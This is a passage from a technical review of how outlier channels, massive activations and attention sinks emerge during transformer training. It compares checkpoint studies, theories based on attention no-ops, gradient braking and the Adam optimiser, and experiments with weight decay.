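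Merrill suggests two ways the growing outliers and shrinking activations could have destabilised the run. Large values cause rounding errors, especially in low precision, and small activations in the early layers produce large gradients when they pass through normalisation. Both suggestions are conjectures, based on these trends appearing in an unstable run. Merrill did not match the growth of outliers to individual loss spikes or compare the run with a stable one. The Pythia results give some reason for doubt, since outliers grew in all nine default models measured, while only two of the 50 runs in the study of seeds had loss spikes. Outliers are evidently not enough to cause a spike, though they might make one more likely.

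### How long the growth continues

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) tracked the first token in the preceding release, OLMo 7B 0424, using checkpoints every 500 steps up to step 10,000, then at steps 25,000 and 50,000, and every 50,000 steps up to 449,000, close to the end of training. The early coverage is much denser than Pythia's after step 1,000, but the published curves come from one layer (24) and one prompt, "Summer is warm. Winter is cold."

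Attention sinks formed quickly at the first token and the full stops, which received 90% to 100% of the attention, averaged over the layer's heads, for the rest of training. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, the gap between the attention logits towards the first token and those towards other tokens kept growing, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the step number. This barely changed the attention weights because the softmax was already close to its limit.

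The length of the first token's vector in the residual stream grew roughly linearly until the end of training, while the vectors of other tokens settled at a small length. The attention pattern was therefore in place long before the first token's vector stopped growing.

Normalisation removes a vector's length, so this growth alone cannot have raised the attention logits. OLMo 7B 0424 also has no learned gains, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on its successor. The rise must therefore have come from a change in the query and key weights or in the direction of the vectors.

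Guo and colleagues measured the length of the vector rather than its individual channels, so their curve does not show when particular channels became outliers. They found abnormal statistics in the checkpoint at step 150,000, suspected a system failure, and replaced its values with the average of nearby checkpoints. That was reasonable for plotting a trend, but it would be worth checking the training loss to see whether the checkpoint falls near a spike.

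Ling-mini, an open model, has public checkpoints up to 20 trillion tokens, much later in training than the models above. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran the same 5,000 texts through four of these checkpoints. The last column below shows the largest activation divided by the median activation for the same token.

| Training tokens | Largest activation | 100th largest | Median at the peak token | Ratio |
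|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion | 7,648 | 1,976 | 3.59 | 2,130 |
| 10 trillion | 9,024 | 3,296 | 3.39 | 2,662 |
| 15 trillion | 9,600 | 8,192 | 4.06 | 2,365 |
| 20 trillion | 10,240 | 8,512 | 1.32 | 7,758 |

The peak had reached three quarters of its final height after the first quarter of training, and it grew by a factor of 1.34 over the rest. The first doubling of the training text added 1,376 to the peak and the second added 1,216, which looks more like logarithmic growth than linear growth. The curve that Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues fitted to Pythia also starts logarithmically, but four points are too few to test it properly.

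The other columns changed less gradually. The 100th largest activation more than quadrupled, so values near the peak became much more common. The ratio changed little until the last stage, when it jumped as the median fell by two thirds. Part of that jump may be an artefact, because the researchers chose a representative layer for each checkpoint and may not have chosen the same one each time.

Chen, Tian and colleagues do not claim that longer training caused the increase, since other parts of the training recipe may have changed between stages. The increase is also small compared with the differences between model families. Across their 24 main checkpoints, the largest activation in each ranged from the low hundreds in some Qwen3.5 models to 696,320 in Gemma 3 27B.

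### Outliers in BERT's normalisation weights

The first studies of when outliers emerge used BERT, a 2018 Google model that learns by filling in masked words. BERT normalises the residual stream after each block adds its output, a layout called post-norm:

$$h_\ell=\mathrm{LN}\big(h_{\ell-1}+F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})\big),\qquad \mathrm{LN}(x)_i=\gamma_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta_i$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the channels of one token. Every layer rescales the stream, so a value cannot build up without limit as it can in a pre-norm model. Its size depends heavily on the gain $\gamma_i$ and the bias $\beta_i$.

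Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, therefore looked for outliers in those parameters. For most models, they counted a channel as an outlier if its gain and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half the layers. BERT-base had two such channels. Setting their 48 gains and biases to zero raised the loss from 2.30 to 4.53, while zeroing 48 random ones had almost no effect. However, when the researchers removed the outliers before fine-tuning, the model recovered most of its performance on later tasks.

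Kovaleva and colleagues trained BERT-medium, a model with 8 layers and 512 channels, and saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps to see when the outliers formed. The gains and biases began to diverge after about 50,000 steps, roughly when the loss began to fall. They left open whether one caused the other. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) later pointed out that the learning-rate warm-up ended at about the same time, so it could account for both changes. Warm-up could also account for the early changes in Pythia.

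Puccetti and colleagues then followed one seed of BERT-base through public checkpoints up to step 2 million and found the same two outlier channels, 218 and 674, at every checkpoint. They fine-tuned the model from each checkpoint to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and then zeroed the outliers. Removing channel 218 clearly hurt accuracy only after step 80,000. The damage increased until about step 1 million, then became erratic. Removing channel 674 alone had no clear effect at first, so the two outliers did not become important at the same time.

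In this BERT run, the positions of the outliers were therefore fixed before the model depended on them. Pythia-410M also settled its leading channels early. McClendon and colleagues saw the same in their own 51-million-parameter model, where the largest activation moved from channel 221 to 308 to 207 and stayed at 207 from about step 5,000. The architecture alone does not determine the positions. Kovaleva and colleagues found outliers in different positions in two published copies of BERT-base, and the positions also differed between Pythia seeds.

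Puccetti and colleagues argued that skewed word frequencies drive the outliers. In BERT-base, the magnitude of a token's activation in the outlier channels correlated with how common the token was in the training text. To test for a causal link, they trained three BERT-medium models from the same initial weights on differently prepared text:

| Training text | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy without the most damaging outlier |
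|---|---|---|
| Separator token after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| About a tenth as many separators | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Separators after sentences, many common words replaced by rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

Making common words rarer greatly reduced the damage from removing an outlier. But the third model still developed two outliers, so the experiment is better evidence of how much the model relied on them than of why they grew. The researchers acknowledge that the altered text also produced a worse model, which may explain part of the effect. They also found outliers in a vision transformer, which reads image patches instead of words, so skewed word frequencies can't be the only cause.

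Removing BERT's outliers makes it predict common words more often, but removing Pythia-12B's last-layer outliers has the opposite effect. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from BERT's architecture and from the different rules for choosing outliers.

### Missing early checkpoints in newer models

OLMo 2 is more recent than Pythia, and its checkpoints are public. Macocco and colleagues found 24 last-layer outliers among the 5,120 channels of OLMo 2 13B, and zeroing them lowered the model's accuracy from 52.1% to 41.0%. They could not tell when the outliers appeared, because by the first public checkpoint the outliers already behaved as they do in the finished model.

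The smaller OLMo 2 models may have the same problem. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), which studies how models copy and retrieve labels, used checkpoints of the 1B and 7B models starting at step 10,000, when they had been trained on 21 billion and 42 billion tokens, respectively. In Pythia-12B, last-layer outliers were already numerous after about 6 to 8 billion tokens.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated part of OLMo 2 1B's training, using 210 billion tokens and changing only 1.8% of the text. The norm of the model's output layer grew almost exactly as in the original run. They did not report on outlier channels, but comparing these in the two runs would show whether a small change in the text is enough to change which channels become outliers, an effect the Pythia seeds can't isolate.

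The nearest evidence for OLMo 3 concerns outliers among attention heads, not channels of the residual stream. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a new architecture trained with OLMo 3's form of QK normalisation, which normalises all the heads in a layer together. Attention logits kept growing, the query and key weights of some heads became much larger than those of others, and the gradient norm eventually spiked. The report attributes these problems to the combination of this normalisation with Muon, an optimiser that updates each weight matrix as a whole.

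### Comparing the models

| Model | Measure | Onset | Location | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | First-token length and leading channels | Long vector by step 1,000, top three channels by 4,000 | Mainly middle layers | Gap to other channels widens until the end |
| OLMo 7B 0724 | Sparsity of activations | Early, no exact step | Embedding and early layers | Outliers grow while typical values shrink |
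| OLMo 7B 0424 | First-token length | Sinks form early | Layer 24, the only one plotted | Roughly linear growth to the end |
| OLMo 2 13B | Channels extreme on most inputs | Before the first public checkpoint | Last layer | Unknown |
| BERT-medium | Gains and biases | About step 50,000 | Normalisation after each block | Gradual divergence |
| BERT-base | Accuracy lost on removal | After step 80,000 | All layers together | Rises to step 1 million, then erratic |
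| Ling-mini | Largest activation | Before 5 trillion tokens | Whole model | Peak grows 1.34 times |

BERT looks like the exception when timing is measured in steps, but its steps contain far fewer tokens. At the original BERT settings of 256 sequences of up to 512 tokens, 80,000 steps cover at most 10.5 billion tokens, about as many as 5,000 steps of Pythia. Those 80,000 steps are 4% of the 2-million-step run. Even a comparison by tokens is rough, because BERT learns from only the 15% of tokens that are masked.

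Checkpoint spacing limits the precision of these dates. The BERT-base checkpoints were 20,000 steps apart when the effect of removal appeared. The first Ling-mini measurement came after 5 trillion tokens, more than 16 times the length of Pythia's entire training run.

The models also differ in how they normalise activations. BERT and Pythia have learned gains and biases that can enlarge particular channels. OLMo 7B 0724 has neither and still developed outliers, so outliers can form without learned gains. OLMo 2 normalises the output of each block instead of its input. This limits how much one block can add to a channel, but a large value in the residual stream reaches the next block at full size. Outliers in OLMo 2 might therefore grow differently even if they start just as early.

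The position of the outliers is harder to separate from the choice of measure. Merrill found the strongest outliers in OLMo's early layers using measures taken across the whole text, while Guo and colleagues found late growth in layer 24 by looking at the first token. The two studies used different releases of OLMo, but both findings could hold for the same model if one set of channels is large for many tokens and another is enormous only at the first. Applying both measures to the same OLMo checkpoints would show whether they do.

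## Theories of why large channels form

Checkpoints show when outliers grow but not why. In some theories, a large activation is useful in the forward pass because it gives attention heads somewhere to put weight they don't need. In another, it is useful in the backward pass because it shrinks oversized gradients. Both kinds of theory address why one token's vector becomes very long, but not why the length is concentrated in a few channels. Most researchers look to the Adam optimiser for that explanation, since it could produce outlier channels even if they served no purpose.

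### Somewhere to put unused attention

Besides a query and a key, each token produces a value vector, which is the content that a head passes on. The head's output at token $t$ is a weighted average of the values up to that point:

$$y_t=\sum_{j\le t}a_{tj}v_j,\qquad \sum_{j\le t}a_{tj}=1$$

The weights $a_{tj}$ come from a softmax, so a head cannot give every token zero weight. When a head has nothing to contribute, it can keep its output close to zero by putting most of its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. Researchers call this a no-op. The first token works well for this because it is the only one that every token can attend to.

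Guo and colleagues reproduced this behaviour in a small artificial task. They generated strings from 64 characters, choosing most characters according to how often each follows the previous one in Shakespeare's text. After any of three trigger characters, the next character instead repeated the one before the trigger. In a one-layer transformer, the feed-forward block learned the frequencies and the single attention head learned the copying. The head attended to the preceding character at a trigger and to the start-of-text marker, whose value vector had shrunk, everywhere else. Removing the head's output ruined the copying but left the other predictions intact.

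The same paper found a similar head in LLaMA2-7B. The head attended to ordinary tokens in computer code but mostly to the first token in Wikipedia articles, and removing its output raised the loss much more on code than on Wikipedia. This is good evidence that a head attends to a sink when it is inactive. But the one-layer network had a sink without an unusually long vector, so the need for a no-op does not by itself explain massive activations.

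A massive activation makes a token's vector nearly constant. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the two largest activations in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 and −1,507 over 100 texts, with standard deviations of 141 and 83. Together they give the vector a length of about 2,970 and an RMS of about 46. RMSNorm divides by the RMS, so before the learned gains are applied, the two activations become about 55 and −32, while a channel at the median of 0.2 becomes 0.004. The next block therefore receives almost the same input whatever the first word is, and each head computes almost the same key and value for it.

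A head can learn queries that match this fixed key. In LLaMA2-7B, attention logits between ordinary tokens were mostly negative, while logits towards the tokens with massive activations were slightly positive, which is enough for those tokens to receive most of the attention weight. The fixed value then adds a nearly constant vector to the head's output, as a bias term would.

If massive activations act as biases, a model with explicit biases should not need them. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this by giving attention an extra trainable key $k'$ and value $v'$ that do not belong to any token:

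$$y_t=\sum_{j\le t}a_{tj}v_j+a'_t v',\qquad \sum_{j\le t}a_{tj}+a'_t=1$$

Models trained this way did not develop massive activations.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested the no-op idea in their 7-billion-parameter models by letting each head scale its output up or down. When the scaling depended on the current token's vector, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 186 and the sink ratio, their measure of how many heads have a sink, fell from 46.0% to 6.4%. Perplexity stayed at 10.1. When each head had a fixed scale instead, the largest activation was still 1,884 and the sink ratio 41.3%. The ability to switch a head off for some tokens and not others therefore removes the need for sinks.

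The same researchers traced how the first token acquires its huge values. It can attend only to itself, so an attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text. In the early layers, this map steers the token towards a particular direction $s$ to which one or two feed-forward blocks respond strongly. For an affected channel $k$, the block's output is approximately

$$F(\tilde h)_k\approx\lambda_k\,(s\cdot\tilde h)^2=\lambda_k\,d\cos^2\theta$$

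where $\tilde h$ is the normalised input, $s$ has length 1 and $\theta$ is the angle between them. For a random direction, $\cos^2\theta$ averages $1/d$, so the output averages $\lambda_k$. For a perfectly aligned input it is $d$ times as large, a factor of 4,096 in LLaMA2-7B. The squaring comes from the gated feed-forward design called SwiGLU when its two input matrices align. Models with linear feed-forward layers, or with none, still reached activations above 600, so this amplifier speeds up the growth but isn't essential to it.

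Whether a token produces a massive activation depends far more on its position than on which token it is. In each of seven models, more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced one when placed first in a text, but they rarely did so later. Near the end of the network, one or more blocks cancel the massive activations by adding values of the opposite sign.

Under the bias theory, growth in the large channels has diminishing returns. If the leading channels hold a share $p$ of the vector's squared length, they reach $\sqrt p$ of their maximum combined length after RMSNorm. In Pythia-410M, the top three channels rose from 74% of this maximum at step 16,000 to 99.5% at the end of training. A need for a more constant vector could therefore explain some of that late concentration. It can't explain much growth once the channels are this close to the maximum, so it is unlikely to be the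 whole reason that the first token's vector in OLMo 7B 0424 kept lengthening until training ended.

### Large activations as a brake on gradients

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the benefit of a long vector in the backward pass. If $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss $L$ at a head's output for token $t$, the gradient at the value vector of token $s$ is

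$$\nabla_{v_s}L=\sum_{t\ge s}a_{ts}\,g_t$$

Attention weights scale both the values passed forward and the gradients passed back. In a text of 2,048 tokens, a sink that receives half of every token's attention receives gradients with a total weight of 1,024. The average token's total is 1, because each token's attention weights sum to 1.

Whether these gradients add up depends on how much they have in common. The first theorem assumes that $g_t=\mu+\varepsilon_t$, where $\mu$ is a component shared by all later tokens and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise with mean zero. The noise has an expected squared length of at most $\sigma^2$, and the expected dot product between the noise at two different tokens is at most $\rho$ in size. With $M_s=\sum_t a_{ts}$ and $S_s=\sum_t a_{ts}^2$, and the attention weights held fixed,

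$$M_s^2\|\mu\|^2\;\le\;\mathbb E\|\nabla_{v_s}L\|^2\;\le\;M_s^2\|\mu\|^2+\sigma^2S_s+\rho\,(M_s^2-S_s)$$

The lower bound grows with the square of the attention the token receives, but it is zero if the gradients have no shared component. In the example above, uncorrelated noise alone would give a root-mean-square gradient of at most $\sqrt{512}\,\sigma$, or about 23 times $\sigma$, rather than one proportional to 1,024. The theorem therefore shows how sinks can concentrate gradients, but it does not guarantee that they do so in a real model.

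Measurements support the idea. Chen, Lin and Yao compared the gradient at the first token with the average over the next 31 positions, in models they had trained and in four open models from the Qwen, Llama and GLM families. The first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times larger. Most of the excess came through the value vectors and some through the keys. None came through the first token's query, because that token has nothing else to attend to.

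RMSNorm then links gradients to activation size. If $y=\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)$, the second theorem gives

$$\|\nabla_xL\|\;\le\;\frac{\max_i|\gamma_i|}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}\,\|\nabla_yL\|$$

To keep the gradient that leaves the normalisation below a target $\tau$, it is therefore enough that

$$\mathrm{rms}(x)\;\ge\;\frac{\max_i|\gamma_i|}{\tau}\,\|\nabla_yL\|$$

If the gains are 1, the incoming gradient is 50 and the target is 1, any activation RMS of at least 50 is enough, so the condition sets no upper limit on the activation. A smaller RMS may also be enough, because the bound describes the worst case.

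The condition also applies to the whole vector, so it does not predict outlier channels. In a model with 2,048 channels, an RMS of 50 could come from every channel having magnitude 50 or from a single channel having magnitude of about 2,263 and the rest being zero.

It is harder to explain why the vector grows. Lengthening it leaves RMSNorm's output almost unchanged, so the gradient through the normalisation is nearly perpendicular to the vector and doesn't push it to become longer. Nor does gradient descent directly minimise the size of the gradients. One possible explanation is that a step at right angles to a vector lengthens it slightly (a step of 1 takes a vector from length 10 to about 10.05), and larger gradients can produce larger steps. But this is only a rough picture, because training changes weights instead of activations, and the theorems do not establish it.

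Chen, Lin and Yao tested their theory with a change they call V-scale, which shrinks short value vectors before attention averages them:

$$\hat v=\frac{\|v\|^2}{\|v\|^2+C}\,v$$

Each head learns its own $C$, which starts at the typical squared length of a value vector at initialisation. Sink tokens usually have short value vectors, so V-scale mostly affects them. If $\|v\|^2$ is a hundredth of $C$, V-scale passes only 1% to 3% of the gradient, depending on the gradient's direction. If $\|v\|^2$ is a hundred times $C$, the gradient is almost unchanged.

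In a 300-million-parameter model, V-scale reduced the median ratio of the first token's gradient to its neighbours' gradients from about 40 to 5.6. Massive activations shrank considerably, but attention sinks remained and became slightly stronger in several layers. The same pattern appeared at 1 billion parameters.

V-scale also changes the forward pass, and that change alone could have produced the result. A control model therefore used ordinary value vectors in the forward pass and applied the V-scale rule only to gradients. Its massive activations shrank by a similar amount, and sinks largely survived. This is strong evidence that gradients through the value vectors help produce massive activations, at least in models of this size.

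The experiment did not test whether massive activations make training more stable. Chen, Lin and Yao report no loss spikes to compare, and the 1-billion-parameter models with and without V-scale finished with nearly identical perplexities on Wikipedia text (22.83 and 22.84). A direct test would keep activations small without weakening the sink's gradients. Sun, Canziani and colleagues came fairly close when they added an extra normalisation to each block's output. Massive activations became much smaller, and perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8. However, they did not measure the sink's gradients, which the normalisation may also have changed.

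### Why the growth collects in single channels

Elhage and colleagues attributed the outliers to the optimiser by ruling out other explanations. They first replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions equally, and the outliers remained. They then rotated the trained model's residual stream and matrices together. The loss barely changed, so rounding in the forward pass did not make particular channels special.

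In another model, Elhage and colleagues used one fixed random rotation between the residual stream and all the blocks. Outliers formed in the coordinates where the blocks computed, but not in the rotated coordinates of the stream. The outliers nearly vanished only when every block had its own rotation. Outliers therefore seem to need many layers that share the same coordinates. Adam was the most likely remaining cause because it rescales each weight separately, though Elhage and colleagues did not consider this proved.

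Earlier work had suggested training with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), whose steps are proportional to the gradient in any coordinate system. Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tried this with a 12-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. Excess kurtosis (per-token kurtosis minus the Gaussian value of 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with SGD and momentum. Adam reached the same loss in about a sixteenth of the steps, so the runs differed in more than how the optimizer depends on the coordinate system. Still, the very large difference in kurtosis, together with the rotation experiments, makes Adam the most likely cause.

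It is less clear how Adam concentrates the growth, and Caples and Neuhaus leave the mechanism open. One plausible reason is that Adam moves a weight further when its gradient is steady than when it is noisy. Dividing by the typical gradient size, which might seem to even out the channels, doesn't remove this difference. Suppose one weight has a gradient of 0.001 at every step, while another's alternates between 1 and −1. Adam moves the first by nearly the full learning rate each time, because its average gradient equals its typical size. It hardly moves the second, because the average gradient is close to zero.

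Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees gives each weight a mixture of the two signals. The average gradient for each weight is then only a thousandth of the gradient's typical size, so Adam moves about 700 times more slowly in the steady direction. Under Adam, a weak but steady signal therefore grows much faster if it has a coordinate to itself. SGD would make the same progress in either coordinate system.

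### Predicted growth rates

Guo and colleagues used a simplified version of their copying task to predict how fast attention logits and vector lengths should grow. Let $\alpha$ be the attention logit towards the sink, with the other logits fixed at zero. Once $\alpha$ is large, the weight left on other tokens is roughly proportional to $e^{-\alpha}$, and so is the error it adds to the prediction. Near its minimum, the loss depends on the square of that error. The gradient therefore shrinks as $e^{-2\alpha}$:

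$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}=c\,e^{-2\alpha}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad e^{2\alpha}=2ct+\text{constant}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \alpha\approx\tfrac12\ln t+\text{constant}$$

Ten times as many steps should add about 1.15 to the logit. Guo and colleagues prove this rate for gradient descent in continuous time, with the sink's value vector held fixed and all its entries equal. They also show that when attention to the sink is high, training removes almost everything from the sink's value vector that could affect predictions. Strong attention and an uninformative value vector therefore reinforce each other.

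The theory only partly matches trained networks. When they trained the one-layer transformer with Adam, the logit followed a logarithmic curve from step 1,000 to step 10,000, then grew faster before levelling off around step 100,000. Growth in OLMo 7B 0424 was also roughly logarithmic for a time, but they rate that comparison as inconclusive. They also prove that the simplified model can reach its minimum loss at any value of $\alpha$ with the right value vector for the sink. The theory therefore explains how a sink strengthens but doesn't prove that every model must develop one.

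They predict that the length of the sink's vector grows linearly, but they support this with a heuristic argument instead of a proof. Let $u$ be the size of the vector's component in the direction that attracts attention. As $u$ grows, the normalised vector gets closer to that direction, and further growth has less effect. They derive an upper limit on its speed under plain gradient descent:

$$\frac{du}{dt}=O\!\left(\frac{\log t}{\sqrt t\,u^3}\right)$$

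Integrating this shows that $u^4$ is at most of order $\sqrt t\log t$, so $u$ can grow only slightly faster than $t^{1/8}$. At that rate, going from 1,000 to 100,000 steps would roughly double $u$. Adam, by contrast, divides the shrinking gradient by its own recent size. As long as the gradient keeps the same sign and stays above the noise, each step is about as large as the learning rate, and $u$ grows linearly.

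Linear growth therefore depends on a nearly constant learning rate. This argument leaves out weight decay, which would stop the growth once it cancelled Adam's steps. Experiments with three-layer networks agree with the broad prediction. The sink's vector lengthened linearly under Adam, while under SGD attention sinks formed without a long vector.

The SGD result is also a problem for a simple version of the gradient theory. Those sinks should still have received gradients from later tokens, yet no long vector appeared. In this small task at least, a sink's gradients seem to produce a long vector only when the model is trained with Adam.

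### Do sinks or massive activations come first?

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that massive activations cause attention sinks. In Alibaba's open model Qwen3-4B, the first token's vector looks ordinary until layer 7. In that layer, the normalisation before the feed-forward block strengthens the vector because much of its magnitude lies in channels with large gains. The feed-forward block then amplifies it into a massive activation, and strong sinks follow in layer 8. When the researchers masked the first token's channels with the largest gains before attention, the sinks weakened.

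This shows that sinks in later layers of a finished model depend on the first token's unusual vector, but not whether the sinks or the vector appeared first in training. Their order within the model is also unclear, because Shi and colleagues also saw a sink in layer 7, where attention comes before the feed-forward block that creates the massive activation. They suggest that the first token's vector already had a nearly fixed direction when it reached that layer's attention. If so, the direction is enough to start a sink, and the huge magnitude comes later.

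Chen, Lin and Yao propose the opposite causal order, in which sinks produce gradients during training and massive activations form in response. Both claims can be true of the same model, because a trained model can depend on massive activations to maintain sinks that could have formed without them. In the three-layer version of Guo and colleagues' task, removing the first layer's contribution after training eliminated both the long vector and the sink. But when such a network was trained with SGD, sinks formed without a long vector.

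Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that normalisation links the two phenomena but that neither requires the other. Their experiments separate them in both directions:

| Model | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra output normalisation, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| Channel-by-channel squashing function instead of RMSNorm | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
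| Loss counted only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |
| Loss counted only at positions 2,048 to 4,096 | 7,193 | 1.2% | 10.6 |

In the two models with altered normalisation, sinks formed without massive activations. This counts against Shi and colleagues' explanation as a general rule, though the explanation may still hold for standard models.

The last two rows seem to conflict with the gradient theory, because training without a loss on early positions made sinks much rarer but increased the largest activation, tenfold in one case. These models might still have had strong gradient concentration, because the sink ratio counts only heads in which the first token's share of attention passes a threshold, while gradients depend on the total attention it receives. A first token that received only 10% of the attention from each of 4,096 positions would still collect gradients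 with a total weight of about 410. Measuring the first token's gradient would show whether it was concentrated in these models.

Existing checkpoint studies don't establish whether attention sinks or massive activations form first. In Pythia, sinks and long first-token vectors had both appeared by step 1,000. In OLMo 7B 0424, attention settles early, which is consistent with the sink forming first, but also with a massive activation having already grown large enough to support a sink. Measuring the sinks, the first token's gradient and its RMS at Pythia's earliest checkpoints could help determine the order.

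### Predictions about timing and stability

| Theory | Onset | Later growth | Effect of preventing large activations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused attention | When heads learn tasks that only some tokens need | Little benefit once a few channels dominate | No instability if heads have another way to do nothing |
| Gradient brake | After sinks form | Depends on the sink's gradients, with no fixed ceiling | Less stable unless something else shrinks those gradients |
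| Adam | As steady gradients accumulate | Continues until the gradient changes sign or weight decay balances it | No direct harm |

All three theories allow an early onset, so it is only weak evidence for any one of them over the others. Late growth is more informative. In the one-layer copying task, attention to the sink began to rise as the head learned to copy, and the loss was close to its minimum by step 1,000. The attention logit kept growing long afterwards, when the loss could barely fall any further. A sink can therefore start because it is useful and keep growing because small gradients keep pushing it in the same direction. If massive activations behave the same way, "early shortcut" and "late drift" could describe different stages of one process.

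The theories disagree more clearly about stability. Elhage and colleagues' model with separate rotations succeeded, which fits the view that outlier channels are a side effect of Adam. But this result does not test the gradient theory, because rotating the coordinates does not shorten a vector, so the model could still have had long vectors that shrank its gradients.

If the gradient theory is right, preventing massive activations could cause loss spikes unless another part of the model shrinks the gradients. Adam largely cancels a uniform change in gradient size, so the spikes would come from one token's gradient dominating the updates to weights that all tokens share. Larger gradients at the sink could then cause both larger activations and more loss spikes, so the two would be correlated even if the activations made training more stable.

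## Controlled training runs that change outlier growth

Researchers test what makes outliers grow by training matched models that differ in one respect. These experiments show that outliers can be made at least ten times smaller without reducing model quality. The evidence on loss spikes is much weaker, because few of the experiments compared them and the changes that made spikes rarer also altered other parts of training.

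### Turning weight decay on and off

McClendon and colleagues trained models of 51, 203 and 380 million parameters on Dolma, an open text collection. They trained all three with AdamW and a weight decay of 0.1. The smallest model was trained on about 39 tokens per parameter, but the largest on only about half a token per parameter. The experiments on weight decay and on individual channels all used the smallest model, with a peak learning rate of 0.0006.

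In that model, all 98 sizeable channels of the sink token in layer 2 grew and then declined, as did 382 of 398 in layer 5. Larger channels tended to peak later. To find the cause of the decline, the researchers took a checkpoint from near the peak and trained it for another 8,000 steps twice, once with weight decay and once without. Both runs used the same text in the same order and kept Adam's running averages, so only the decay term differed.

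Without weight decay, the median channel magnitude kept rising. With weight decay, it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate followed its usual downward schedule. Weight decay therefore caused the reversal, and the schedule strengthened it.

That result applies to typical channels. At a constant learning rate, the largest activation levelled off instead of declining, so weight decay can raise the max-to-median ratio even while limiting the outlier's growth.

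McClendon and colleagues also varied the decay coefficient $\lambda$ from 0.05 to 0.4. Each doubling made the outlier peak earlier by roughly the same number of steps, and without decay it did not peak during the period they observed. The peak magnitude scaled approximately as $\lambda^{-1/2}$, so four times as much decay roughly halved it. Four settings are too few to establish an exact law, but more decay clearly produced an earlier and smaller peak. McClendon and colleagues do not report how these changes affected the loss or the number of loss spikes.

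Weight decay also limits massive activations in much larger models. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model without weight decay, the largest activation exceeded 12,000, compared with 3,818 in their standard model. Neither perplexity nor the sink ratio improved, so the larger activations apparently didn't help the model.

Although moderate weight decay holds down massive activations, *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that it gave more heads an attention sink. Sinks formed even without weight decay, while too much decay impaired training and weakened or removed the sinks.

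The same study limited each token's attention to a window of recent tokens. When the window was short, no sink formed. With longer windows, the sink was on the first token of the text, not the first token in each window. A short window limits how many later tokens can send attention, and therefore gradients, to the first token. The result fits both the unused-attention theory and the gradient theory, so it does not favor either.

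### The balance between growth and decay

A channel gets its value from the rows of the attention and feed-forward output matrices that write to it. Let $w$ be all of those weights together, and let $\tilde g$ be their gradient after Adam's rescaling. An AdamW step replaces $w$ with $w'=w-\eta(\tilde g+\lambda w)$, which changes the squared length by

$$\|w'\|^2-\|w\|^2=-2\eta\left(\langle w,\tilde g\rangle+\lambda\|w\|^2\right)+\eta^2\|\tilde g+\lambda w\|^2$$

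McClendon and colleagues drop the last term because $\eta^2$ is tiny. The weights then grow whenever

$$\tilde G=\frac{-\langle w,\tilde g\rangle}{\|w\|^2}>\lambda$$

The quantity $\tilde G$ measures how strongly Adam pushes the weights further in the direction they already point, relative to their size. Growth stops when $\tilde G=\lambda$.

To predict the peak, McClendon and colleagues assume that the activation's magnitude $m$ is proportional to $\|w\|$. They also assume that the push, $\|w\|\tilde G$, varies with size as $c\,m^q$. Setting $\tilde G=\lambda$ then gives

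$$c\,m^q\propto\lambda m\quad\Longrightarrow\quad m_{\text{peak}}\propto\lambda^{-1/(1-q)}$$

The measured exponents, from −0.51 to −0.57, correspond to values of $q$ between about −0.96 and −0.75. McClendon and colleagues take $q$ to be −1, which means that the push halves when the activation doubles. At a constant learning rate, with the constants absorbed into $c$ and weights that start near zero, the equation has the solution

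$$\|w\|^2=\frac{c}{\lambda}\left(1-e^{-2\eta\lambda t}\right)$$

The weights first grow in proportion to $\sqrt t$, as McClendon and colleagues observed, and then level off at $\sqrt{c/\lambda}$. At the peak learning rate they used, the exponential has a time constant of about 8,300 steps, which is reasonably consistent with an outlier that peaked near step 20,000.

Random steps could produce the same two patterns without any steady push, because they also lengthen a vector. This effect comes from the $\eta^2$ term that the model drops. If the random part of each step has length $\eta\sigma$, it adds $\eta^2\sigma^2$ to the squared length, while decay removes $2\eta\lambda\|w\|^2$. The two balance at

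$$\|w\|^2=\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2\lambda}$$

This version also predicts $\sqrt t$ growth and a final size proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$. It might also explain why a falling learning rate made the median decline more, since the final size here depends on $\eta$. But random steps should increase the weight norms of all channels by similar amounts, so they cannot explain why a few channels grow faster than the rest.

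Measurements on Pythia-410M give more direct evidence of a steady push. After Adam's rescaling, $\tilde G$ was above the decay coefficient of 0.01 for the large channels and near zero for random ones. The same calculation with raw gradients gave about 0.0001, far too little to offset the decay. Large channels therefore depend on Adam's rescaling to stay large, which supports the view that the optimiser is largely responsible for them.

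The balance model accounts for the rise and peak of the outlier's activation but not its decline. During the decline in the 51-million-parameter model with a decay of 0.1, the length of the outlier's weights rose from 10.8 to 11.5, but the activation per unit of weight length fell from 4.2 to 3.2. The activation, which is the product of the two, therefore fell from about 45 to 37, or 19%.

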